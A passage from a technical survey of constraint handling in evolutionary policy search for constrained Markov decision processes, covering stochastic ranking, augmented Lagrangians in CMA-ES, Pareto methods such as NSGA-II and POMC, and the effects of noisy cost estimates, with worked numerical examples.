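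The smooth objective also loses the unit independence that made P_f attractive. If all returns were ten times smaller, B would score highest at P_f = 0.45, although the sort would behave as before. The sort and the objective can rank individual pairs differently too. In a direct comparison with true costs, C beats D 55% of the time, but f_SR always ranks D higher. The bound therefore concerns how accurately the strategy climbs a related penalty function, whose coefficient may be too low, as is common with penalty functions.

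### The feasibility guarantee that remains

Stochastic ranking by itself offers none of the four guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes. It can rank an over-budget policy first even when costs are known exactly, so it doesn't ensure a feasible limit. It doesn't track accumulated excess, so it can't use it to bound the average. It rules out safe learning because it deliberately lets over-budget candidates become parents, and it gives no guarantee for new episodes. The multipliers in the 2023 algorithm do respond to past excess, but they barely change at the published step size.

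When costs are exact, a search can use stochastic ranking to choose parents and still return a feasible policy, if it finds one. It stores the best feasible policy found so far and returns that policy at the end. Runarsson and Yao likewise count only feasible solutions in their results, but 24 of their 30 runs on one function found none at P_f = 0.475.

Another option is to lower P_f to zero before the search ends, so that the final generations use feasibility rules. When costs are noisy, either option ensures only that the policy appears feasible, and the stored policy's recorded cost tends to be lower than its true cost because selection favors policies with lucky evaluations.

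## Augmented Lagrangians in evolution strategies and CMA-ES

A squared hinge penalty leaves the search slightly over budget, and an augmented Lagrangian learns to correct this excess during the search. For a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget by c = J_C − d (negative if it is under), the score is

h = J − λc̃ − (μ/2)c̃², with c̃ = max(c, −λ/μ).

The multiplier λ is the weight on cost, as before. Here μ is the penalty factor, whereas earlier it was the number of candidates a strategy keeps. *Augmented Lagrangian Constraint Handling for CMA-ES* (Atamna, Auger and Hansen, 2016) gives this function for minimisation and credits Arnold and Porter with first using it in an evolution strategy, in 2015. SMC-ES, described in a later section, also uses this function.

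Completing the square shows how the function relates to an ordinary penalty:

h = J − (μ/2)·max(0, c + λ/μ)² + λ²/(2μ).

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is a squared hinge with coefficient μ/2 and a budget lowered by λ/μ. At λ = 3.2 and μ = 0.2, the search ranks the five policies as if the budget were 9 instead of 25, with a penalty of 0.1 times the square of any excess.

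### How the quadratic term selects B

| Policy | c | c̃ | Plain Lagrangian, λ = 3.2 | Augmented, λ = 3.2, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | −20 | −16 | 124 | 85.6 |
| A | −5 | −5 | 116 | 113.5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 123.2 | 123.1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 124 | 121.5 |
| D | 35 | 35 | 68 | −54.5 |

B ranks first, which is impossible with any plain multiplier. C loses 2.5 points to the quadratic term, while B loses only 0.1. E loses most of its bonus for unused budget because the bonus stops growing once a policy is 16 units under budget.

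On the earlier graph of return against cost, B lies just below the straight line from E to C, so no plain multiplier ranks it first. The augmented Lagrangian replaces the line with a curve that bends upwards. At these settings, the curve touches B and passes 1.6 above C. With λ = 3.2, B ranks first for every μ above 1/15.

The highest augmented score is still an upper bound on the best feasible return, since a feasible policy's score is never below its return. At these settings the bound is 123.1, 3.1 above B's return, because the score rewards B's unused unit of budget. At λ = 0 and any μ above 1.6, the bound falls to 120, which equals B's return. Varying μ as well as λ therefore closes the duality gap for single policies.

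But the gap can require a very large μ. Suppose the list also included a policy on the extended line from E through C that was only 0.1 over budget and had a return of 124.32. At λ = 3.2, B would outrank that policy only if μ were above about 800.

B returns 120, 4 less than the optimal mixture of C and E. But with B, every episode runs a policy whose expected cost is within budget, whereas the mixture runs C, which is over budget, in four episodes out of five. If the search can represent the mixture as a single randomised policy, that policy scores 124 under the augmented Lagrangian and ranks above B.

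### The updates compared with dual ascent

One generation of the algorithm that Atamna and colleagues built on CMA-ES works as follows, in the terms used here.

1. Draw candidates around the centre and rank them by h at the current λ and μ.
2. Move the centre to the weighted average of the best ones, and adapt the step size and covariance matrix as usual.
3. Evaluate the new centre. Let c′ be its excess over the budget and c the old centre's.
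4. Set λ ← max(0, λ + μc′).
5. Raise or lower μ.

A plain Lagrangian solver also searches with a fixed multiplier, measures how far the cost exceeds the budget, and then updates the multiplier. Its step size η for the update is a separate setting, whereas in the augmented method the penalty factor μ is also the step size. The augmented method runs the search for only one generation between updates, although a plain solver can do that too.

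The update uses μ as its step size so that λ takes over the part of the penalty per unit of cost that came from the quadratic term. At a policy with excess c above the cutoff, one more unit of cost lowers h by λ + μc, and the update sets the new λ to this sum. For example, mixtures of C and E gain 3.2 points of return per unit of cost. At λ = 3 and μ = 0.2, the best mixture is one unit over budget, so the update sets λ to 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2. With the new λ, the mixture exactly on budget scores higher than every other mixture, whereas a plain Lagrangian at λ = 3.2 gives all of them the same score.

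This is why μ doesn't have to grow without limit, as it does with the squared hinge alone. Atamna and colleagues adapt it by two conditions. For a policy with k parameters, μ grows by a factor of 2^(1/4k) if either of these holds:

- μc′² < 3|h′ − h|/k, where h′ and h are the scores of the new and old centres
- 5|c′ − c| < |c|

Otherwise μ falls by a factor of 2^(1/k). The quantity μc′² is roughly how much the change in λ alters the new centre's score. If it is small compared with the effect of moving the centre, λ is changing too slowly. The second condition holds when the centre is off the budget and its excess has changed by less than a fifth of its size. Lowering μ the rest of the time keeps the quadratic term from making the search problem badly scaled.

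With ten parameters, μ doubles after 40 increases. A network with 10,000 weights would need 40,000 increases, so the starting value of μ would matter for most of a realistic run. The documentation for pycma, the CMA-ES developers' Python library, gives 1.15 as the new default for a constant named chi_domega. If μ changes by this factor, as the constant's name suggests, five increases double it regardless of the number of parameters.

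The updates may not settle on B. Suppose μ stays at 0.2, costs are exact, and the search picks the highest-scoring of the five policies each time. Each update with B lowers λ by 0.2. When λ reaches 2.8, C scores highest, and one update with C raises λ to 3.8, where B scores highest again. The search then runs B five times for every time it runs C, and the average cost is exactly 25. The quadratic term has replaced a cycle between C and E with a milder one between B and C. If μ is above 1.6, λ falls to zero and B remains the highest-scoring policy.

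While μ is fixed, the bound on accumulated excess for plain multipliers still holds, so the total excess of the centres' estimated costs after K updates is at most (λ_K − λ₀)/μ. This bound does not cover the candidates around the centres. If μ varies, it limits only a total in which each excess is weighted by the value of μ at that update. Penalties, rejection, feasibility rules and stochastic ranking provide no such bound.

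### Linear convergence, proved and simulated

Evolution strategies typically converge linearly on unconstrained problems, meaning that the distance to the optimum shrinks by about the same factor in each generation. Atamna and colleagues wanted to keep this property under a constraint. They tested their algorithm on seven functions of ten variables, each with one linear constraint that was active at the optimum, so the best solution lay on the constraint boundary. The functions included a sphere, a stretched ellipsoid with a condition number of a million, and the Rosenbrock function, which has a curved valley. All function and constraint values were exact.

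In these tests, the centre converged linearly to the optimum. The step size and the distance from λ to its optimal value shrank at the same rate, while μ became constant. On the most stretched problems, progress stalled early until the covariance matrix had adapted.

The benefit of learning the matrix depended on the problem. Compared with two earlier strategies that used one candidate per generation and a fixed matrix, the new algorithm needed up to 1.5 times as many evaluations on the sphere. On the ellipsoid with condition number 100, it needed about 1.3 times fewer. With a condition number of a million, it reached a rough target about 167 times faster.

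These results are encouraging because rejection works poorly in this situation. When one constraint is active at a smooth optimum, the objective improves fastest straight across the boundary. As a search approaches such a point, the angle θ from the earlier boundary analyses goes to zero, and progress under rejection keeps slowing. The augmented Lagrangian lets the search cross the boundary and creates a smooth peak where rejection would create an abrupt drop.

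Simulations suggest convergence on more problems than the proofs cover. *Analysis of Linear Convergence of a (1 + 1)-ES*, also from 2016 and by the same three researchers, studies a strategy with one candidate per generation and one linear constraint. *Linearly Convergent Evolution Strategies via Augmented Lagrangian Constraint Handling* extends the approach to several active linear constraints. Both require that doubling the distances of the solution and the multipliers from their optimal values quadruples the difference between the augmented Lagrangian and its value at the optimum. Convex quadratic functions with linear constraints meet this condition.

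The problem then looks the same at every scale. The distances of the solution and the multipliers from their optimal values, divided by the step size, form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. The chain's rules don't change as the search approaches the optimum. The papers prove that the strategy converges linearly if this chain is stable, but they don't prove that it is stable. For problems with several constraints, the evidence comes from simulations on sphere and ellipsoid functions.

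Policy search violates most of these premises. Expected cost isn't linear in a network's weights, and return isn't quadratic. Near a smooth optimum, both may be close enough to these forms for the theory to describe the last stage of a noise-free search, but the theory doesn't establish whether the search reaches that stage.

*On invariance and linear convergence of evolution strategies* (2020) identifies another change from the usual scheme, in which any increasing transformation of the objective leaves the search unchanged. An augmented Lagrangian loses this invariance because it adds return to cost. If every return in the example doubled while λ and μ stayed at 3.2 and 0.2, C would score higher than B, at 261.5 to 243.1.

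The paper argues that the method should at least be unaffected by shifting or rescaling the objective and by rescaling the constraints, and connects this property to linear convergence. If returns double, the ranking stays the same as long as λ and μ also double, and the update rules preserve this relationship. The starting values still have to match the units of return and cost, and pycma provides a function that sets the initial multipliers from data.

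### Squaring a noisy cost

A search that runs real episodes can only estimate the excess c. If its estimate ĉ averages the costs of n episodes with standard deviation s, the expected value of ĉ² is c² + s²/n. The quadratic term therefore subtracts an extra (μ/2)s²/n on average, ignoring the cutoff at −λ/μ.

The next table uses λ = 3.2, μ = 0.2 and four episodes per policy. The standard deviation is 20, except for the uneven version of A, which has a cost of 100 in one episode out of five and zero in the rest.

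| Policy | Score with exact cost | Average score, four episodes |
|---|---|---|
| E | 85.6 | 83.1 |
| A | 113.5 | 104.1 |
| A, uneven | 113.5 | 76.8 |
| B | 123.1 | 113.3 |
| C | 121.5 | 111.5 |
| D | −54.5 | −64.5 |

If all policies have the same standard deviation, those near or above the budget lose about 10 points each, and B keeps its lead over C. E loses less because many of its estimates fall below the cutoff, where the score no longer changes. But the uneven A loses 36.7 points and drops below E, although its expected cost is 20 and its return is 40 higher than E's.

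Marking down unpredictable policies does not necessarily make a search safer, because the size of the deduction depends on the number of episodes. With 100 episodes, the uneven A loses only 1.6 points, though its risk is the same. The deduction can also favour policies that are over budget. If C had a safety cost of exactly 30 in every episode, it would keep its score of 121.5 and beat B by 8 points on average. A search could remove most of this bias by subtracting an estimate of s²/n from ĉ², but the score would be noisier.

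Averages also don't show how often a single generation ranks policies in the wrong order. With four episodes per policy, C outranks B in 52% of comparisons under the augmented Lagrangian and 43% under feasibility rules. With 100 episodes, the rate falls only to 44% under the augmented Lagrangian, but to 2% under feasibility rules. A good multiplier makes the return from extra cost roughly equal to the penalty for it, so the best policies have nearly equal scores and small errors are enough to swap them. A larger μ separates B and C more, but it also magnifies the errors.

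Estimation error also affects the multiplier. A plain Lagrangian solver can make η small so that errors average out, but here the step size is μ. With μ = 0.2 and a standard error of 10, the error in each update of λ has a standard deviation of 2. An estimate that is 10 too low can take λ from 3.2 to about 1.2, where C beats B by 10 points. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.2, as in the earlier example with η = 0.02, would take 400 episodes for each evaluation of the centre. Using a separate, smaller step size for λ would take fewer episodes.

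The update does suit noisy costs. It uses the new centre's cost rather than a winning candidate's, so running the centre on new episodes gives an unbiased estimate of its excess over the budget.

The rule for μ works less well. Suppose the centre stays exactly on budget, so both c and c′ are pure error. The condition 5|c′ − c| < |c| then holds in only about 6% of generations, because two independent errors are rarely that close. For a network with 10,000 weights, exact returns and the settings above, the other condition adds about 2% of generations. The penalty factor therefore falls in more than 90% of generations, even if it is already too small to favour B.

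No published analysis of these strategies with noisy constraints seems to exist. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* describes the need for noiseless constraints as a limitation in Bayesian optimisation (a method that fits a statistical model to past evaluations). The calculations above suggest that this limitation also applies to evolution strategies. The method may still work to some extent, since averaging many candidates and slowing the updates would offset some of the error.

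### Replacing the constraint with a model

In *Augmented Lagrangian, penalty techniques and surrogate modeling for constrained optimization with CMA-ES*, Dufossé and Hansen (2021) tested the method on problems with up to 28 constraints and proposed better default settings based on the search's stability and performance. They also found cases where the augmented Lagrangian fails, and showed that replacing the constraints with fitted models (surrogates) overcomes some of the difficulties.

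How much information about a constraint a model should use is an open question. *Modeling an Augmented Lagrangian*, a Bayesian optimisation paper, argues that treating a constraint as simply met or broken ignores the distance to the boundary, and uses the augmented Lagrangian to exploit that distance. In *Classification-Based Linear Surrogate Modeling of Constraints for AL-CMA-ES*, Girardin, Hansen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier to predict only the sign of a constraint value, then built a linear function from it for the augmented Lagrangian to use. To their surprise, this solved classes of problems that the original method couldn't solve with the true constraint values.

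A classifier might help with episode costs because it learns from many candidates, so isolated wrong labels would matter less. But it would introduce a different bias if costs were skewed. The earlier policy, which incurs a cost of 300 in one episode out of ten, is over budget but looks feasible in most four-episode tests. A classifier trained on those labels would classify it as feasible, however many labels it had.

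### A test with 5,001 parameters

Atamna and colleagues tested only problems with ten variables. Bertrand, Broniatowski and Stummer (2026), in *Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization*, ran pycma's augmented Lagrangian on a regression model with 5,001 coefficients. The task was to minimize the sum of the coefficients' absolute values while explaining at least 99.9% of the variance in the data. Both quantities were exact. They limited CMA-ES to a diagonal covariance matrix to keep the computation manageable.

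Starting from a feasible solution with a total of 147,328, pycma found 84 improvements in about 5,000 evaluations and reached 145,610, a reduction of 1.2%. It found nothing better in the rest of its 500,000 evaluations. Bertrand and colleagues' own method, which changes each coefficient in proportion to its size, reached 141,864 after two million steps and was still improving.

Bertrand and colleagues credit the augmented Lagrangian with the early progress, because it let the search move along the boundary, and blame the diagonal matrix for the stagnation. They also tried a fixed penalty, which produced no improvement at any coefficient, but they used it in a different variant of CMA-ES that had numerical problems. The comparison never changes only the constraint handling or only the matrix, so it can't confirm either explanation. It does show that the method can stall early in a space the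 size of a small policy network, even without noise.

They left CMA-ES out of a second task, which had about 404,000 network weights, because a full covariance matrix would have needed about 1,300 gigabytes of memory. A diagonal version would have fitted easily, but they judged it unsuitable for weights of such different sizes and didn't test it.

### A slower outer loop

*Hybrid Augmented Lagrangian Method for General Constrained Optimization via Evolutionary Algorithms* (Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis, July 2026) presents HyAL, which runs an evolutionary algorithm at fixed multipliers until it stops improving, and only then changes the multipliers and penalty factors. This is closer to classical dual ascent, which also assumes a nearly complete search between multiplier updates. A penalty factor grows if the solution violates its constraint by more than a small tolerance and shrinks otherwise.

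Unlike the function above, theirs squares only violations and has no cutoff, so the linear bonus keeps growing with the unused budget. At λ = 3.2 and a penalty factor of 0.2, E scores 124 and B scores 123.2. B scores highest of the five policies only for λ between about 2.92 and 3.16, compared with 2.93 to 5.26 for Atamna and colleagues' function.

Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis tested HyAL on ten problems with exact values, running it 100 times on each of the first nine and 25 times on the last. The best version used particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move towards the best positions that they and their neighbours have found. It ended within tolerance of the known optimum in every run on eight problems and in 78 runs on another. Pycma's augmented Lagrangian succeeded in at least 98 runs on three problems and in 81 on a fourth. It succeeded in fewer than half the runs on four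 others and in none on the remaining two.

The last problem, the only control task, had many variables. HyAL came within tolerance at some point in all 25 runs but ended within tolerance in only 11. Pycma satisfied the constraints in this task, but its objective value was far from the best. IPOPT, a standard solver that uses exact gradients, solved the problem in a fraction of a second in every run.

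Another experiment switched off HyAL's multiplier updates, which turns it into a quadratic penalty method. It did just as well on the six problems where the optimal multipliers are zero, but failed in every run on the four where they are nonzero. This is expected, given the excess that a squared hinge leaves, and it is the most direct evidence here that learning λ helps an evolutionary search.

The comparison with pycma is less clear because HyAL used far more evaluations. It had 4,096 candidates per generation, while pycma's default for a problem with two variables is six. HyAL's stopping rules require at least 100 generations in each inner search and at least 50 multiplier updates, so each run takes more than 20 million evaluations. That is practical when each evaluation only computes a formula, but evaluating policies would take at least 20 million episodes.

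Noise would also cause a problem, because each inner search returns the best-scoring candidate it has found, and that candidate's cost estimate would tend to be too low by chance. HyAL would therefore need to run that candidate on new episodes before each multiplier update.

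## Pareto methods

Pareto methods treat return and episode cost as separate objectives, maximising return and minimising cost. Unlike an augmented Lagrangian, they don't have to learn how much return a unit of cost is worth. They produce a set of policies with different trade-offs, and the user picks from this set at the end.

Policy X dominates policy Y if X's return is at least as high as Y's, its cost is no higher, and at least one of the two is strictly better. For example, B dominates any policy with a return of 110 and a cost of 28. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. In the running example, return and cost both rise at each step from E to A to B to C to D, so all five are on the front. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a cost constraint as a way to select a feasible point on this front.

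### Sorting and crowding in NSGA-II

The best-known Pareto method is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. One generation works as follows:

1. Create N children from the N current policies, evaluate them, and pool all 2N.
2. Put every policy that no other dominates into front 1. Set these aside, find the non-dominated policies among the rest for front 2, and continue until every policy has a front.
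3. Fill the next generation front by front, until a front no longer fits.
4. From that front, keep the policies with the largest crowding distance.

Crowding distance measures how isolated a policy is. *A First Runtime Analysis of the NSGA-II on a Multimodal Problem* (2022) gives the definition. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front and gives the policies at both ends an infinite distance. Every other policy gets the difference between its two neighbours' values, divided by the objective's full range. The algorithm then adds up each policy's distances over the objectives.

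| Policy | Return part | Cost part | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| A | 60/120 | 19/55 | 0.85 |
| B | 40/120 | 10/55 | 0.52 |
| C | 60/120 | 36/55 | 1.15 |
| D | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

If only four of the five policies fit in the next population, NSGA-II drops B, the best feasible policy. Its crowding-distance calculation ignores the budget and ranks B last because B has close neighbours on both sides, but a user with a budget of 25 would want closely spaced policies there.

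The main waste in Pareto methods comes from spreading policies along the whole front. If 100 policies have costs evenly spaced between 5 and 60, only about 18 are within 5 units of the budget. Policies at the ends of the front also survive even if they are useless. For example, a policy that keeps a robot standing still has zero cost, so only another zero-cost policy can dominate it.

Pareto selection may also choose candidates from opposite ends of the front. If an evolution strategy averages the weights of such different policies, the resulting policy may not be useful. Pareto selection therefore suits algorithms that keep a population of separate policies better than those that move a single centre.

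### Giving feasibility priority

Constrained domination extends Deb's feasibility rules to several objectives, which reduces the search effort wasted on policies that exceed the budget. The only change to the rules is that ordinary Pareto dominance decides between two feasible policies.

With a budget of 25 and cost still an objective, constrained domination puts E, A and B in the first front, C in the second and D in the third. B is now at one end of its front, so it has an infinite crowding distance and survives. But if the population has room for only three policies, the search loses C, which is part of the optimal mixture. If return is the only objective, constrained domination is identical to feasibility rules.

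Another option is to minimise violation instead of cost. Rahimi and colleagues describe this as turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one with an extra objective. E, A and B all have zero violation, so B dominates the other two, and the front is B, C and D. This keeps the search away from overly cautious policies, but the front is useful only for this budget or a higher one.

### One search for many budgets

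If cost is treated as an objective, a single search can serve several budgets. With the five policies, a user whose budget rises from 25 to 40 can switch from B to C without running another episode, and one whose budget falls to 15 can switch to E.

Roostapour, Neumann and colleagues (2018) prove a guarantee of this kind in *Pareto Optimization for Subset Selection with Dynamic Cost Constraints*. Their problem is to choose a set of items with high value and limited cost. The algorithm, POMC, stores the non-dominated sets it has found. It repeatedly picks one at random, adds or removes each of the n items with probability 1/n, and stores the result unless a stored set dominates it.

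If the value function has diminishing returns, POMC efficiently finds, for every budget up to B, a set with at least 32% of the best value possible under a slightly smaller budget. If B later increases, POMC efficiently finds such sets for the new budgets too. A greedy method that only adds items as the budget grows can do far worse. In one of the paper's examples, with n = 100, it ends with a value of 3.5 when the optimum is 28.

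POMC also wastes less effort on high-cost solutions because it assigns a value of −∞ to any set whose cost exceeds B + 1. A policy search could do the same with a wider margin. For example, a cap of 35 would discard D but keep C.

In Roostapour and colleagues' experiments, NSGA-II did better than POMC when item costs were random but worse when costs depended on the structure of a graph. They attribute the worse results to NSGA-II's limited population and to crowding, which spreads that population along the front. *Biased Pareto Optimization for Subset Selection with Dynamic Cost Constraints* (2024) adds biased selection and a warm-up phase to POMC, and reports faster adaptation to new budgets with the same approximation guarantee. Roostapour and colleagues' guarantee allows for an approximate cost function, but not for random errors that change from one evaluation to the next. There is also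 no reason to expect a policy's return to show diminishing returns in its network weights, so the 32% guarantee doesn't carry over.

### Supported points and mixtures

A policy on the front is supported if, for some fixed penalty per unit of cost, it has the highest return minus penalty. On a graph of return against cost, the supported policies are on the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. E, C and D are supported, while A and B are not. A mixture of E and C with the same cost as A, 20, has a return of 108, compared with 100 for A.

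*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls a set of policies a convex coverage set if it contains a best policy for every weighting of the objectives. E, C and D form such a set here. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), this set is enough if policies may randomise, because mixtures of its policies give the rest of the front. If only deterministic policies are allowed and the user's preferences aren't linear, the search needs the full Pareto front, including A and B.

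The best mixture for any budget can be read off a front in four steps:

1. Sort the policies by mean cost.
2. Remove any policy that is below the line between two others, until none is.
3. Find the two neighbours with costs c₁ ≤ d < c₂.
4. At the start of each episode, run the more expensive one with probability (d − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁), and the cheaper one otherwise.

For d = 25, this runs C with probability 0.8 and E with probability 0.2, which solves the constrained Markov decision process for these five policies. For d = 15, it runs C with probability 0.4 and E otherwise, and returns 92, compared with 60 for E alone. For d = 40, it mixes C and D and returns 153. A mixture of two policies is optimal only if they are neighbours on the hull, so mixing E and D to a mean cost of 25 returns only 104.

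If the search can represent every randomised policy, there are no unsupported points, for the same reason that there is no duality gap. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums then reach every Pareto-optimal policy. This guarantee does not extend to evolution over deterministic networks, which is one argument for storing a front instead of searching at a series of fixed weights on the safety cost.

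Tchebycheff scalarisation, a different scalar score, can also find B. It multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best possible value by a weight, then minimises the largest result. The best values in the example are a return of 180 and a cost of 5. With a weight of 19 on return and 60 on cost, B scores 1,140, C 1,500 and A 1,520, so the method selects B. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version to balance several rewards, but they keep cost as a constraint. They note that the best possible values are unknown, and that estimating them means solving a separate constrained problem for each reward.

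### Mixing when single episodes matter

Whether a mixture is acceptable depends on who bears the cost. If the cost is wear on one machine over hundreds of episodes, the average matters, and the mixture of E and C is within budget. If each episode affects a different person, four people in five get C, which exceeds the budget on its own.

Under a per-episode constraint, a mixture is acceptable only if every policy in it satisfies the constraint. A chance constraint can accept a mixture even if one of its policies violates the constraint, because the mixture's probability of exceeding the budget is the weighted average of its policies' probabilities. Mixing adds more risk when each policy's cost varies less between episodes. If each policy's episode costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, an episode exceeds 25 with probability 48% under B and 51% under the mixture. With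 a standard deviation of 1, the probabilities are 16% and 80%.

The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes doesn't combine this way. If E always costs 5 and C always costs 30, the weighted average of the two is 25, but the worst tenth of the mixture's episodes all cost 30.

A Pareto front of mean return and cost also doesn't show how much a policy's results vary between episodes. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the usual Pareto front depends on expected returns, and studies other solution sets for users who care about the whole distribution. The steady and uneven versions of policy A have the same mean return and cost, so they occupy the same point. POMC would keep whichever version it found last. A search could separate them by adding the share of episodes over budget as a third objective, though it would need a larger population to cover the front.

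### Lucky policies on the front

Noise affects a front more than a single ranking, because one lucky estimate can eliminate many good policies. For example, the luckiest of 100 copies of C would enter the front with a return of 140 and an estimated cost of about 5. It would dominate A and B more than nine times in ten, and E about half the time. An elitist archive, which deletes dominated policies and never re-evaluates the rest, could lose the whole feasible part of its front. A new policy could then enter only with a return above 140 or an estimated cost below 5.

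Choosing the final policy adds another error. Suppose a front contains 56 policies whose true costs are the integers from 5 to 60, return rises with cost, and each cost estimate has a standard error of 10. The user picks the policy with the highest return among those that look feasible. The chosen policy is over budget 99% of the time, and its median true cost is 36. This happens because any over-budget policy may look feasible by chance, and the user picks the highest-cost policy that does. With 100 episodes per policy, the chosen policy is still over budget 47% of the time, though rarely by more than 3 units.

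Constrained domination makes this worse in one respect. The policy with the highest return in the first front is the most likely to be misjudged, and its infinite crowding distance makes it the least likely to be removed.

Theoretical results on re-evaluation are mixed. *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (Dinot, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple algorithm that keeps all non-dominated solutions. If noise is rare and each solution is evaluated only once, the algorithm finds the Pareto front of a standard bit-string problem as fast as it would without noise. Re-evaluating every solution in each iteration makes the running time grow faster than any polynomial, even at much lower noise rates. The noise in this study randomly flips bits before an evaluation, so a wrong value is still the true value of a nearby solution. That may not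 hold for a cost estimate that is too low by chance.

Dang, Opris and colleagues (2023) consider a more damaging kind of noise in *Analysing the Robustness of NSGA-II under Noise*. With probability p, an evaluation adds a large error to all objectives. They prove that GSEMO, another name for POMC, fails badly on every problem with this noise, despite its strong guarantee without noise, because it deletes large parts of its population indiscriminately. On one benchmark, NSGA-II still covers the front in polynomial time if p is below one half, but takes exponential time if p is above one half. Episode costs fit this model only loosely, since nearly every estimate contains some error.

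### Probabilistic dominance and re-sampling

One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no test of dominance with a probability. Suppose C's estimated cost over four episodes is 22 and B's is 26. Ordinary dominance would remove B, but if nothing else is known about the costs, the probability that C's true cost is lower is only 61%. A rule that requires a probability of 95% would keep both. Under such a rule, the front contains many policies that the search can't yet distinguish.

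*Evolutionary Optimisation of Multi-objective Problems using Confidence-based Dynamic Re-Sampling* describes a method that keeps sampling until the likelihood of selecting the correct solution reaches a set level, so it takes more samples where the noise is larger. If the measured gap between B and C equalled the true gap of 6, a search would need about 60 episodes of each to separate them at 95% confidence.

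Another approach uses fewer episodes by re-evaluating only the solutions in the archive. In *Elite Accumulative Sampling Strategies for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Fieldsend (2015) calls this, based on experiments, the most effective re-sampling approach so far. The algorithm regularly re-evaluates elite solutions and averages all the results for each one. If C enters the archive with an estimate of 15 from four episodes, and 36 further episodes average 30, its estimate rises to 28.5.

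After this correction, A and B belong on the front again, but the archive can restore them only if it has kept them. In *Efficiently Identifying Pareto Solutions when Objective Values Change*, Fieldsend and Everson address this problem for solutions that can leave the front and return as their estimates change.

These methods improve comparisons between policies, which are easier to make than comparisons between a policy and the budget. Sixty episodes may be enough to show that policy B has a lower safety cost than policy C, but showing that B's cost is below the budget of 25 takes over a thousand.

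Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025) handle both comparisons in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*. Their algorithm, e-cAPE, repeatedly chooses which candidate to sample from a fixed list. When it stops, it returns the non-dominated feasible candidates and rejects each of the others as either infeasible or dominated by a feasible candidate. The whole answer, including the reasons for rejection, is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

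The sampling effort for each returned candidate depends on the larger of 2σ²/Δ² and 2σ²/η², where σ measures the noise, Δ is the candidate's margin in the dominance comparisons, and η is its distance from the constraint boundary. With σ = 20, B's term is 800, about 90% of the total for the five policies. Even with δ = 0.1 and the smaller confidence margins that Kone and colleagues use in their experiments, B would need roughly 3,600 episodes.

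An algorithm can reject a candidate either for missing the limits or for being dominated by another candidate, so it only needs to establish whichever takes fewer samples. In a simulation based on a trial of an arthritis drug, the 75 mg dose was close to the safety and efficacy limits but worse than the 150 mg dose. The algorithm could reject the 75 mg dose as dominated without determining whether it met the limits. It needed fewer samples than a method that first identified all feasible doses.

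### Evolution with safety cost as an objective

Tests of Pareto selection on policies with a safety cost seem to be rare. The closest is the planner in *Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022). At each step of an episode, it uses a learned model of the environment to evolve neural networks with 26 or 83 weights. It evaluates 100 networks over ten simulated steps and stores them in a MAP-Elites grid. It then executes the first action of the network with the lowest predicted cost, using reward to break ties.

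The Pareto version, PS-ME, sorts the stored networks into non-dominated fronts and takes parents from the best front. A simpler version, S-ME, takes parents only from networks with zero predicted cost and adds random ones if there aren't enough. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum without crossing a forbidden range of angles, and to raise the tip of a double pendulum (Acrobot) without going above a limit.

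| Method | Pendulum reward | Pendulum unsafe steps | Acrobot reward | Acrobot unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-ME | −2.27 | 0.58% | 1.65 | 1.42% |
| S-ME | −2.20 | 0.63% | 1.64 | 1.10% |
| MAP-Elites, ignoring cost | −2.53 | 3.01% | 2.12 | 25.6% |
| CPO | −6.06 | 1.73% | 0.94 | 5.43% |

In a 200-step Acrobot episode, PS-ME spent about three steps in the unsafe region and plain MAP-Elites about 51. But Pareto selection itself made no clear difference, since the 90% confidence intervals of PS-ME and S-ME overlap on every measure in the table. The comparison with CPO mostly shows the benefit of planning with a learned model and known reward and cost functions. The learned model is deterministic, so the planner's estimates contain model errors but no episode noise.

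*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) trains compact policies with a safety-aware evolution strategy that applies Pareto sorting to scenarios instead of policies. The strategy finds the scenarios with the worst combinations of reward and constraint violation and evaluates new candidates on those. This reduces the computation per generation and focuses training on difficult cases, but the average safety cost on these scenarios overstates the average over all scenarios.

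*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) compares swarm controllers produced by a cross-entropy method and CMA-ES. Any collision ended a training episode. Tests of the same controllers with and without this rule showed that the cross-entropy controller explored more but depended on surviving minor collisions, while the CMA-ES controller was more cautious. The paper places both on an exploration–safety Pareto front, though two controllers are too few to determine where that front lies.

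### From the front to the chosen policy

Guarantees of finding a whole front exist mainly for simple problems with exact values. *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) cites proofs that NSGA-II with a large enough population size N covers the fronts of two bit-string benchmarks in an expected number of evaluations on the order of Nn log n and Nn², where n is the number of bits. No comparable result covers neural network policies. If a search found every supported policy and the exact cost of each were known, the four-step recipe would give an optimal mixture for any budget within the front's range.

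When cost estimates are noisy, a guarantee holds for the chosen policy only if it covers every policy the user could have chosen. Separate 95% intervals for each policy aren't enough, because the choice favours policies whose costs were underestimated. If all the intervals hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, they cover the chosen policy however the user selects it. They also cover a mixture of policies, since the error in its estimated cost is a weighted average of its policies' errors.

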